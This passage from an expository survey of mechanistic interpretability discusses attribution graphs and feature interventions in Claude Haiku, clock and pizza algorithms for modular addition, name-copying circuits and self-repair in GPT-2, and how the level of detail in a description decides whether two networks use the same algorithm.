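How a researcher groups features can change the procedure a diagram shows, even when the evidence stays the same. If a researcher put the Dallas and Texas features into one box called "Texan places", the diagram would no longer show the step from Dallas to Texas. It would show Texan places and capitals leading to Austin, which is correct at a coarser grain. Separate boxes let a researcher describe a two-step procedure, but drawing them does not establish that Haiku follows one.

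A claim about a circuit's algorithm depends partly on how its features are labeled, and the labels can be wrong. When Ameisen and colleagues studied how Haiku adds 36 and 59, they labeled one feature as representing a sum ending in 5, but it detected that the two numbers ended in 6 and 9. This mistake puts the feature at the wrong point in the procedure, because the feature detects a condition that leads to the result, not the result itself.

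### What the interventions add

To test the Dallas diagram, Lindsey and colleagues changed features inside Haiku itself. They fixed the features' labels and groups before measuring the effects. When they set the Dallas features to a negative multiple of their usual activity, the Texas and "say Austin" features weakened, "say a capital" hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they did the same to the "capital" features, "say a capital" weakened and Texas hardly changed. Suppressing "say a capital" made Haiku complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

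In the most telling experiment, Lindsey and colleagues found Haiku's California features with a prompt about Oakland, then suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones on the Dallas prompt. Haiku answered "Sacramento". If it had relied only on a memorized link between Dallas and Austin, this swap should not have produced California's capital. Similar swaps worked with places that are not American states, though some needed a stronger intervention.

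These results support the algorithmic claim that Haiku uses an intermediate representation of the state to choose the capital, because the particular changes predicted from the diagram occurred in the original model. The diagram alone would have described only the replacement model.

Some of the agreement between a graph and an intervention is automatic. The technique holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so effects on features before that layer always match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in Haiku's answers. Ameisen and colleagues also acknowledge that they usually perturb whole groups of features and choose the layer with the largest effect, which makes the check coarse.

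Predictions about the effects of suppressing features can be coarse, as the prompt 36 + 59 shows. Suppressing the features for the final 6 of 36 led Haiku to answer 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. Suppressing those for the final 9 of 59 should then have given 92, as if it had added 6 to 6, but Haiku answered 91.

Across pairs of features, the influence a graph predicted had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how much removing the first feature changed the second. One layer after an intervention, the changes in the replacement model and the original model had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they diverged over later layers. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their descriptions may be accurate only "at a very coarse level".

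Because the attention patterns are fixed, a graph also cannot explain why the model moved information to a position, though it can trace which information arrived there. For example, when asked to choose the year the Second World War ended from three options, Haiku picks B, 1945. The graph traces the answer to a feature that is active on the correct option, but it does not show how Haiku recognized that option as correct. Circuits of attention heads address that part of the computation more directly.

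Lindsey and colleagues found their graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the Dallas case is a selected success. An algorithmic claim is easier to judge when researchers say beforehand what would count against it. For example, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* describes two conditions that Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set for concluding that a model plans its rhymes. The model has to represent the planned word before writing it, and that representation has to affect what the model writes.

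### Whether the graph matches the original model

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that the Dallas graph directly explains the substitute model, and explains Haiku only if the substitute is faithful. A faithfulness test that only compares the two models' outputs cannot distinguish mechanisms that agree on every test input. This argument applies fully to an untested graph, but it is weaker against the California swap, which Lindsey and colleagues carried out in Haiku itself. Transcoders must match the output of every MLP sublayer as well as the final answer, which rules out some alternative mechanisms but not all.

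In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a replacement for a model with 0.6 billion weights chose the same next token as the original 98.7% of the time. The paper concludes from this that a poor decomposition does not explain why a circuit found in larger models was missing from the small one. Such high fidelity makes a poor decomposition less likely, but a replacement could still reach the same tokens through different steps.

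*DifFRACT* (2026) also compares outputs and reports a looser match for the image generator FLUX.1[schnell] after replacing all 32 of its MLPs at once. The pictures kept their overall composition but lost accuracy in textures, small objects and sharp edges.

Researchers can compare mechanisms directly when they already know the correct one. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, uses a toy network that computes a Boolean function with a known circuit. A cross-layer transcoder could match the network's behaviour while replacing a multi-step chain with a sum of one-step connections. The usual pressure towards sparsity can encourage this.

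Ameisen and colleagues had seen a milder version of this. On a prompt that asks for Copenhagen's country, transcoders trained separately for each layer gave a path through seven Copenhagen features in a row. A cross-layer transcoder collapsed them into features at the first layer. This made the graph easier to read, but it also hid how Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthened each other.

This bias toward flattening removes intermediate steps, so it gives little reason to doubt the Texas step in the Dallas graph, which appears despite the bias and passed the swap test. The direct route from Dallas to Austin is less certain, because it could be a memorized association in Haiku or a longer path that the transcoder shortened. Training separate transcoders for each layer and comparing the graphs would help to decide between these explanations.

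Even a correct circuit may account for little of a model's behaviour. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reviews work by Marks and colleagues, who built circuits from sparse autoencoder features and scored them by replacing everything outside the circuit with its average activity. A score of 1 means the circuit by itself reproduces the behaviour, and 0 means it does no better than the averages alone. The circuits small enough for Marks and colleagues to interpret scored 0.21.

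A circuit found in a graph for one prompt may also not operate on other prompts. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced which features produce a linear probe's reading, using 100 prompts for each concept. The graphs differed in their peripheral features, but a core of features recurred more often than randomly chosen features would, though less clearly for reasoning than for other concepts. This is a weak test, because with so many features available, a random one will seldom appear in any given graph. The core features could also be connected differently on different prompts, in which case the procedure would vary even though the features did not.

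## Modular addition: one task, several algorithms in same-sized parts

In the Dallas example, the choice of features and groups partly determined which procedure the researchers could describe. The parts and the procedure are easier to separate in very small networks trained on arithmetic, because researchers know the exact function and can test every possible input. Networks with the same number of attention heads and neurons seem to have learned modular addition by different procedures. If so, their algorithms differ at the same level of granularity.

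The sum is modular addition. Modulo 12, for example, 5 + 9 = 2, as on a clock.

### Adding by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons to add modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. The network soon got the training pairs right but did badly on new pairs until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. Memorizing the training pairs would not have been enough to answer the new ones, so the network must have learned a way of adding.

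The network first looks up an embedding for each number, a list of values that it learned in training. Nanda and colleagues found that the embeddings place the numbers on circles. On one circle, the number *t* is at the angle *wt* and has the coordinates (cos *wt*, sin *wt*). For a modulus *n*, *w* is *k* × 360°/*n*, where *k* is the circle's frequency, or how many times the numbers go round the circle between 0 and *n*. The network then has to add the two inputs' angles. It has only their cosines and sines, but two trigonometric identities give the cosine and sine of the sum:

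cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*

sin *w*(*a* + *b*) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*

Finally, each candidate answer *c* gets a score, which is highest for the correct answer:

cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*) = cos *w*(*a* + *b*) cos *wc* + sin *w*(*a* + *b*) sin *wc*

At the lowest frequency modulo 12, each number is 30° from the next, as on a clock face. The number 5 is at 150°, with coordinates (−0.87, 0.5), and 9 is at 270°, with coordinates (0, −1). The first identity gives (−0.87 × 0) − (0.5 × −1) = 0.5, and the second gives (0.5 × 0) + (−0.87 × −1) = 0.87. These are the coordinates of 60°, the position of 2. Adding the angles gives the same result, because 150° + 270° = 420°, or one full turn plus 60°.

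The answer 2 scores 1, but 1 and 3 still score 0.87, so a little noise could lead to a wrong answer. A second circle, at frequency 5, widens the gap. On this circle each number is 150° from the next, so 1 and 3 score −0.87. Adding the scores from both circles gives 2 for the correct answer, 0 for its neighbours, and 1 for the next-highest answers, 0 and 4.

Nanda and colleagues' network relied on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of the five cosine scores explained 95% of the variance in the network's actual scores. When they removed these frequencies, the network did no better than chance, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance. The removals are strong evidence that the network uses these five circles. The claim that it combines the inputs by multiplying rests more on fitting formulas to its heads and neurons, and was later disputed.

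### Averaging instead of multiplying

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call this procedure the clock and another that they found the pizza. They trained transformers to add modulo 59, using 80% of the 3,481 possible pairs, and closely compared two one-layer models, each with four attention heads and 512 neurons. Model B had ordinary attention, while Model A's attention weights were the same for every position and every input.

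This matters because the clock needs products such as cos *wa* × cos *wb*. Ordinary attention can compute them because it multiplies information from one position by a weight that also depends on the inputs. With fixed weights, Model A can only add the two embeddings before they reach the neurons, but it still learned to give the right answers.

The pizza uses the same kind of circle as the clock, but it takes the midpoint between the two embeddings:

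½(cos *wa* + cos *wb*, sin *wa* + sin *wb*) = cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2))

The final bracket is a point at half the summed angle. The factor in front of it depends only on the difference between the inputs and determines the midpoint's distance from the centre. For 5 + 9, half of 420° is 210° and the factor is 0.5, so the midpoint is at 210°, halfway out from the centre. Doubling 210° gives 420°, which is equivalent to 60°, so the answer is again 2.

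The doubling is necessary because pairs with the same sum can have midpoints on opposite sides of the centre. For example, 1 + 1 is also 2, but its midpoint is at 30° rather than 210°. Doubling either angle gives 60°. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on the line through these two directions, and the area closest to that line is a pair of opposite slices, like those of a pizza.

The network can double an angle using absolute values, each of which two neurons can compute because |*x*| = max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*). If the midpoint is (*x*, *y*), then |*x*| − |*y*| is roughly the cosine of the doubled angle, and (|*x* + *y*| − |*x* − *y*|)/√2 is roughly its sine, both multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre. For 5 + 9, the midpoint (−0.43, −0.25) gives the point (0.18, 0.35), which is at about 63°. The closest number is 2, at 60°.

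The pizza's score for a candidate answer is the clock's score multiplied by the size of the factor:

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)

For 5 + 9, the correct answer scores 0.5 instead of 1, and its lead over 1 and 3 falls from 0.13 to 0.07. When the inputs differ by 6, the factor is cos 90° = 0, so every answer scores 0. The numbers 4 and 10 are on opposite sides of the circle, as are 5 and 11, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, even though 4 + 10 = 2 and 5 + 11 = 4. For such pairs, the midpoint on this circle therefore doesn't determine the sum.

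A circle with another frequency can help. The circle with frequency 2 puts both 4 and 10 at 240°, so their midpoint is as far from the centre as possible. Doubling that angle gives 120°, which doesn't distinguish 2 from 8 because both are there on this circle. But the point opposite 240° is 60°, the position of 2 on the original circle. Zhong and colleagues found circles in Model A's embeddings that work this way, but these circles had little effect on the trained model's answers.

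Model A relied mostly on combining several ordinary pizzas. Since 59 is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite each other, and the nearly opposite pairs are different at each frequency. Model A's main circles had frequencies 17, 3 and 44. For inputs that differ by 26, the factor is only 0.03 on the first circle, but 0.53 on the second and 0.34 on the third. Model A's accuracy was 32.8% when Zhong and colleagues kept just one circle of its embeddings, and 91.4% when they kept three.

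### Telling the two apart

Zhong and colleagues derived two measurements from the formulas. The first, gradient symmetry, compares how the two inputs' embeddings affect an answer's score. The gradient for an embedding is the direction in which a small change would raise the score fastest. In the pizza algorithm, the score depends only on the sum of the embeddings, so the two gradients are identical, with a cosine similarity of 1. In the clock algorithm, the effect of one embedding depends on the other. For 5 + 9 and the answer 2, the gradients point towards 150° and 270°, and their cosine similarity is −0.5. For an ideal clock, the cosine similarity would average 0 over all pairs.

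The second measurement, distance irrelevance, is the average spread of correct-answer scores among input pairs with the same difference, divided by the spread among all pairs. It is 0 in an ideal pizza, with one circle or several, because the difference between the inputs completely determines the score. A value near 1 means that knowing the difference hardly helps to predict the score.

| Measurement | Model A (fixed attention) | Model B (ordinary attention) |
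|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

The scores in Model A also fit the pizza formula better. When Zhong and colleagues isolated each circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores and the clock formula about 75%. Both formulas need testing because each explains about 81% of the variance in scores that the other produces, as *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports. The 95% that Nanda and colleagues found for the clock formula is therefore too high for a pure pizza, but their network could have been a mixture of the two.

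Model B may also be a mixture, since its gradient symmetry was well above 0. Zhong and colleagues blended fixed and ordinary attention in different proportions. As the share of ordinary attention rose, the networks changed fairly sharply from pizza-like to clock-like, and wider networks changed at a higher share. In some networks, certain circles may work as clocks and others as pizzas. After several attempts, they also trained a wider network with fully ordinary attention that met their criteria for a pizza, so the type of attention influences the algorithm but does not determine it.

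Only 34% of the one-layer networks in these experiments had circular embeddings, so neither algorithm, as described, covers the rest.

Models A and B have the same parts at every level of granularity: one layer, four heads, 512 neurons, and circles that each take up two dimensions of the embeddings. If the function is defined as the map from pairs of numbers to answers, they also learned the same function for the same reason, though their scores differ because the pizza algorithm separates the correct answer from the others less clearly for some pairs. A researcher who reported only which circles mattered could describe both models in almost the same way and miss that they combine the inputs differently.

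### One algorithm behind both?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, by Gavin McCracken and colleagues, argues that clocks and pizzas are versions of a single algorithm, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. According to the theorem, if a modulus is a product of whole numbers that share no factors, the remainders after dividing by each of them identify the answer. Since 12 = 3 × 4, one can add 5 and 9 modulo 12 by working out the sum modulo 3 and modulo 4. Both results are 2. The first leaves 2, 5, 8 and 11 as possible answers and the second leaves 2, 6 and 10, so the answer is 2.

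This exact method would not work for a prime modulus such as 59. McCracken and colleagues argue that networks do something similar with numbers that are close together on a circle. Modulo 12, the neighbours of 2 at frequency 1 are 1 and 3. At frequency 5, the numbers go round the circle in the order 0, 5, 10, 3, 8, 1, 6, 11, 4, 9, 2, 7, so the neighbours of 2 are 9 and 7. If one group of neurons is active when the answer is 1, 2 or 3, and another when it is 9, 2 or 7, both groups are active only when the answer is 2. The general algorithm is to choose a few frequencies, narrow down the answer on each circle, and combine the results. It does not specify how the network narrows down the answer on each circle, so both a clock and a pizza can implement it.

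If a network uses this algorithm, its number of frequencies should grow with the logarithm of the modulus. According to McCracken and colleagues' theorem, four random frequencies modulo 59, or eight modulo 10,000, are enough for at least an even chance that the correct answer beats every other by more than a tenth of the maximum score. The number of frequencies in their trained networks did grow roughly logarithmically, whether the networks had ordinary attention, fixed attention or none. The theorem assumes that each circle contributes a clean cosine, as in a clock, so for pizzas the measured numbers are better evidence.

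McCracken and colleagues use "algorithm" for the strategy of the whole network, and point out that earlier researchers had used it for what happens at a single frequency. Their account covers a larger unit in less detail, but a researcher could make either change alone. "This circle narrows the answer to 1, 2 or 3" describes one circle in little detail, while "The network runs three pizzas and adds up their scores" describes the whole network in more detail.

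The accounts are therefore compatible, much as McClamrock thought that a network's procedure and a coarser psychological one could both be algorithms. The general algorithm still excludes some procedures. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) finds that Llama-3.1-8B solves sums about hours, days and months by first computing the ordinary sum, such as 14, and then converting it to the right cycle, which gives 2 for months. A network that narrows down the answer modulo 12 directly never represents 14 as a separate result.

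### Whether trained networks use the clock

A follow-up paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), challenges the distinction between clocks and pizzas. It argues that networks with fixed and ordinary attention learn the same algorithm, and that the clock does not arise naturally. The researchers studied all the neurons with a given frequency together, including those in two models that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both the supposed clock and the supposed pizza, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance in the neurons' inputs, and the points filled a disc, as the midpoints in the pizza algorithm do. If attention had already added the angles, as in the clock, the points would lie on a circle.

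Their explanation starts with what a typical neuron receives, which is one wave for each input. If both waves have the same phase, φ, the total is

cos(*wa* + φ) + cos(*wb* + φ) = 2 cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ)

The first cosine is the same factor that appears in the pizza algorithm, so the signal shrinks with the difference between the inputs in the same way. Across hundreds of trained networks, the phases were usually nearly equal with either type of attention.

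But some of their own results suggest that the two types of network are not identical. They recalculated Zhong and colleagues' measurements and found that neither measurement always distinguishes between the types, though the averages differed. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions, the gap between the types was 0.21 for distance irrelevance and 0.77 for gradient symmetry. The gap between either type and a network that keeps the two embeddings separate was between 1.1 and 1.4. They also found a few neurons in the ordinary-attention networks that responded to the summed angle directly, so attention does some of the multiplication that a clock requires. The results are good evidence that pure clocks are rare, but weaker evidence that the type of attention makes no difference to the procedure.

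More recent results show that this is hard to settle from outputs. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, networks that add modulo 31 had very clock-like outputs: their distance irrelevance was 0.976 to 0.990, and adding the pizza formula to the clock formula barely improved the fit to their scores. But Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also measured high distance irrelevance in networks that have no attention and keep the two embeddings separate, so clock-like scores do not show that a network produced them in the way Nanda and colleagues described.

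### Which grain makes two algorithms the same

A researcher can also describe the pizza in more detail. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied networks with 512 neurons and no attention that add modulo 23. Each neuron had a single frequency, and the phase of its output weights was twice the phase of its input weights, so the pizza's doubling is present in each neuron. A neuron that responds most strongly to a midpoint at 210° adds most to the score of the number at 420° (the same angle as 60°), which is 2 in the example modulo 12.

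A single neuron is an unreliable guide to the sum because it is active for many different sums. Neurons with the same frequency have evenly spread phases, so most of their errors cancel when the network adds up their outputs. If the neurons squared their inputs instead of replacing negative values with zero, the errors would cancel exactly. Each frequency would then contribute a score proportional to cos²(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*), which is the pizza formula with its first factor squared.

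Whether two networks use the same algorithm therefore depends on how much detail the description includes:

| Description | A clock and a pizza | Two pizzas with different frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| The network narrows down the answer on several circles and combines the results | Same | Same |
| It multiplies coordinates, or averages embeddings and doubles the angle | Different | Same |
| Each neuron has a particular frequency and phase | Different | Different |

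*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) argues that a useful comparison has to specify a level of abstraction. If the description has only one step, from input to output, all networks that compute the same function are equivalent, and if it includes every weight, only identical networks are.

They tested a method for comparing networks without first working out their algorithms. They wrote six procedures for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sorted the list, and two looked for duplicates by counting. They built 100 networks for each procedure and measured how similar the internal representations were on a scale from 0 to 1. Average similarity was 0.43 among the sorting procedures but 0.01 between sorting and counting. The sorting networks therefore partly resembled one another,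 as expected of procedures that match in outline but differ in detail.

*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) also looks for what separately trained networks have in common, in this case small subspaces that are necessary and sufficient for a task. Like the recurring subspaces of autoencoder features, these do not by themselves show what procedure the networks use.

Networks can also appear to use different algorithms because of how researchers describe their parts. Earlier work found that networks use nearly every frequency for modular multiplication but only a few for addition. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, attributes the difference to the order in which researchers arranged the numbers. Modulo 5, the powers of 2 are 1, 2, 4 and 3, and then they repeat. Since 4 is 2² and 3 is 2³, a network can multiply them by adding the exponents. The sum is 5, which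 is 1 modulo 4, so the product is 2¹, or 2. Arranged by exponent, the numbers form a circle, and multiplying them works like adding hours on a clock.

The most useful amount of detail depends on what a researcher wants to predict. A researcher can use McCracken and colleagues' general algorithm to predict roughly how many frequencies a network will need for a larger modulus without knowing how each circle works, but needs that knowledge to predict which sums a damaged network will get wrong. When Zhong and colleagues reduced Model A to a single circle, its accuracy fell to zero for particular differences between the inputs, as the pizza formula predicts, whereas Model B's accuracy did not depend on the difference.

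## Circuits of attention heads: same procedure, different parts

In modular addition, networks with the same parts seem to have used different procedures. In language models, by contrast, researchers have found different attention heads carrying out what looks like one procedure. The best-studied example is a circuit that chooses between two names.

### Choosing the right name

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) studied GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of the main clause and John is its subject. On 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small scored the correct name above the subject 99.3% of the time. The correct name led by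 3.56 logits on average, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

A simple procedure for the task is to find the names, rule out any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues argued that GPT-2 small does this with 26 heads, which they sorted into seven classes.

| Step | Class of head | What the heads do |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the repeated name | Duplicate token heads | Link the second "John" to the first |
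| | Previous token heads and induction heads | Detect the same repetition together, using the word that follows the first "John" |
| Rule it out | S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | Make the copying heads attend less to "John" |
| Output the other name | Name mover heads | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| | Negative name mover heads | Lower the scores of the names they attend to |
| | Backup name mover heads | Copy the name when the name movers are missing |

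Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the answer. Ordinary activation patching can also change what every later part of the network computes, so it cannot show whether a head affects the answer directly or through other heads. They therefore developed path patching, which changes a head's output only along a chosen route. They took the replacement values from sentences with three different names, which have no repeated name and no single right answer. By patching the direct route to the final scores, they found three name movers in layers 9 and 10. By patching the routes into those heads, they found four S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8, and one more round led them to the heads that detect repetition.

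In other experiments, they found that if a name mover attended fully to a name, that name was among the five words it promoted most in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also varied the sentences to separate two things the early heads might pass on, the repeated name and the position where it first occurred. Patching in outputs from sentences where the repeated name first occurred in a different position cut the lead by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Outputs from sentences with a different name in the same position had less than 8% of that effect. The early heads therefore mainly pass on something like "the fourth word is repeated" rather than "John is repeated".

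To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output on the three-name sentences. The circuit kept 87% of the lead. They then removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the leads. The two leads were similar when the removed heads were a random set or an entire class, but a search for the worst case found sets for which they differed by up to 3.09, almost as much as the original lead. The circuit is therefore incomplete. It also leaves out what the MLP sublayers do, although the model could not perform the task without the ones after the first layer.

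### Two claims in one circuit

The work claims that GPT-2 small finds the repeated name and avoids it, which is a claim about procedure, and that particular heads carry out each step, which is a claim about location. Path patching mostly supports the claim about location. The experiments on names and positions support the claim about procedure because they show what one step passes to the next.

Wang and colleagues also tested a prediction that follows from the procedure alone. If the model avoids repeated names, repeating both names should cause more errors. When they added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John a third time instead, the error rate was 0.4%. However, a model that chose the name with the fewest mentions could behave the same way, so this test is not enough without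 the experiments on position. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these sentences without knowing the circuit.

"Name mover" describes a role, as "throttle" does in McClamrock's carburettor example, while "head 9 in layer 9" identifies a part. The part that fills a role in a network can change while the role remains.

### The same roles in different heads

The attention heads that carry out a procedure can change during training while the procedure stays the same. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied Pythia, a family of open language models. Pythia's developers saved 154 checkpoints of each model over about 300 billion tokens of training. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. At each checkpoint, they kept the fewest connections that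 preserved at least 80% of the model's performance.

In the 160-million-weight model, one head in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion, but the model kept predicting the right name. The same thing happened on a task that requires completing a date with a later year. Late in training, the main head for finding the next item in a sequence lost that role just as another head took it over.

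To check whether the procedure had changed too, Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the model's performance depended on each step of the name circuit. For example, if cutting the route from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers lowers the lead by 2, and cutting the routes from all earlier heads lowers it by 3, the S-inhibition step scores 67%. Scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final copying step. They stayed stable even when individual heads changed roles.

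These scores show that the roles persisted, but they could miss some changes in procedure. Tigges and colleagues selected the heads afresh at each checkpoint for behaving like name movers, S-inhibition heads and so on. A model that kept these roles but passed different information between the heads could therefore get similar scores, although a separate check confirmed that position still mattered to the S-inhibition heads. The models also share a design and training data, and the task is easy. Tigges and colleagues expect that harder tasks, which allow more solutions, might give different results.

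### The same heads on a different task

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether a model uses the name circuit for other tasks. In their test task, the prompt lists three coloured objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one. GPT-2 Small did poorly on this task, so they used GPT-2 Medium, where they first found a similar name circuit.

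Merullo and colleagues took the most important 2% of heads at each stage of each task. Of the 32 heads in either circuit, 25 were in both, an overlap of 78%. In both tasks the model detects a repeated word, uses it to determine where to attend, and copies a word from earlier in the text, but the middle step differs. In the name task, the S-inhibition heads signal which name not to copy. In the colour task, three other heads pass on which object the question is about, which directs the copying heads towards the right colour. When they stopped these three heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, about what guessing among three colours would give. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads had almost no effect.

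The S-inhibition heads were active in the colour task too, but they spread their attention over all the colours. Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and a negative name mover to attend to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes, and the copying heads attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the name circuit. This is good evidence that the connection between inhibition and copying works on both tasks. It does not show that the model could fix its own errors this way, because the researchers specified which colours were wrong.

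The circuits for other pairs of tasks overlapped much less. Of the 18 components that GPT-2 Medium used to pick a later year, only three were in the name circuit. In larger models, even the name and colour tasks shared fewer of their top ten heads, with five in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Several of the top heads for names in GPT-2 XL still copied words in the colour task, but they were not among the most important heads for that task. Merullo and colleagues did only a preliminary analysis of these larger models, and they note that there is no settled way to measure how much two circuits overlap.

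### What happens when researchers remove a head

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the lead fell by only 5%, though they had expected the name task to fail. Eight other heads now had the largest direct effects on the answer, and they called these backup name movers. In the intact model, only four of the eight behaved much like name movers. Two others copied both names equally, and two mostly copied the subject.

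Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found it in a 7-billion-weight version of DeepMind's Chinchilla model. They removed one attention layer at a time on 1,209 prompts about facts. When they removed a middle layer, changes later in the network restored about 70% of the score that the top answer had lost. Wang and colleagues had suspected that self-repair came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. Dropout cannot be the only cause, because McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without it.

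Some self-repair happens without any other component replacing the one removed. Late MLP sublayers often lower the score of the leading answer. Suppose an attention layer adds 3 to the score of "Paris" and a later MLP responds by subtracting 2, for a net gain of 1. Removing the attention layer also removes the MLP's subtraction, so the score falls by only 1. An experimenter who expected a drop of 3 would conclude that the network had compensated for the other 2.

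*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measured self-repair for individual heads on ordinary text by comparing a head's direct contribution to the correct word's score with the drop in that score after the head was removed. If the head contributes 0.5 and the score drops by 0.2, self-repair accounts for the other 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. The final rescaling step could restore roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, because removing a head often shortens the activation vector, and rescaling the shorter vector amplifies everything that remains.

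A claim that a head is "where" the model copies a name can therefore mean that the head does the copying in the intact model, or that the model cannot copy without it. The name movers fit the first description but not the second. Rushing and Nanda think circuit searches can still work, because a few heads matter far more than the rest and a search only has to find those. But a search may wrongly include or exclude borderline heads, and removing heads one at a time can miss the backups entirely.

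Newer methods search for backups directly. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removes the name movers first, then tests which other heads become more important, and this recovers the known backups. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage to the answer did not reveal the backups, so they respond to the loss of the name movers in particular. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) questions the term "repair". It concludes that the opposition between heads already exists in the intact model, as in the Paris example, and that removing a head only exposes it.

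Layers can also oppose each other in normal operation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. The effect does not appear in GPT-2, so it cannot explain the backup name movers. In models that have it, finding where a layer writes information does not establish that the information lasts beyond the next layer.

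### A finer search for the same circuit

Researchers have studied self-repair in single heads, whole layers and neurons, each time asking which parts compensate when another is removed. McGrath and colleagues described late MLPs that lower the leading answer's score. Rushing and Nanda later found that a few neurons in the final MLP often accounted for much of this effect, and that these neurons differed between prompts. Their finer search located the effect more precisely but left the description of what happens much the same.

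Software now makes it easy to change the granularity of a circuit search. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia et al., 2026) introduces CircuitKIT, a library with 13 search methods. For the name task, a user can score either whole components, such as heads and MLP sublayers, or individual neurons. Either way, the library returns a list of parts with a score for how much each one matters.

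The arithmetic shows why a finer list does not contain a new kind of explanation. Several of the methods estimate what patching would do without running every patch. If *xᵢ* and *x′ᵢ* are the values of one activation on the normal and altered prompts, and *gᵢ* estimates how much the model's lead changes per unit of that activation, the score of a component is

*s* = Σᵢ (*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*) *gᵢ*.

A head in GPT-2 small computes 64 numbers, or channels, at each position before writing to the residual stream. Suppose only four of them differ between the prompts, and they contribute 1.5, 0.6, −0.4 and 0.3. The head's score is their sum, 2.0. A search by channel would report the four contributions separately.

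The separate numbers would show that one channel produces most of the effect and that another reduces it. They could also reveal a head whose channels contribute 2 and −2, which a search by head would discard because its total is 0. But they would not show whether the channels carry the repeated name, its position or something else. Wang and colleagues learned that the position mattered by changing the sentences while still treating heads as whole units.

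A finer search can still help researchers find a better procedure. If two groups of channels in a head matter on different prompts, the head may be doing two jobs, though researchers would need a separate experiment to test that.

Some methods also limit the choice of grain. ACDC, which CircuitKIT includes, removes connections between whole components one at a time, so it cannot search by neuron. The results also depend on what replaces the removed parts, such as zeros or average values. According to Seth and colleagues, changing the replacement can reverse the ranking of search methods, so a disagreement about which heads belong to a circuit may come from the measurement rather than the model.

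### How many circuits fit the same behaviour

Searching every possible part may not remove the uncertainty. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search in full. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

At least two procedures can determine whether exactly one of A and B is true. One checks that A or B is true and that they are not both true. The other checks whether A is true without B, or B without A. Their outputs always agree, but their intermediate results can differ. When A and B are both true, both steps of the first procedure ("A or B" and "A and B") are true, while both steps of the second ("A without B" and "B without A") are false.

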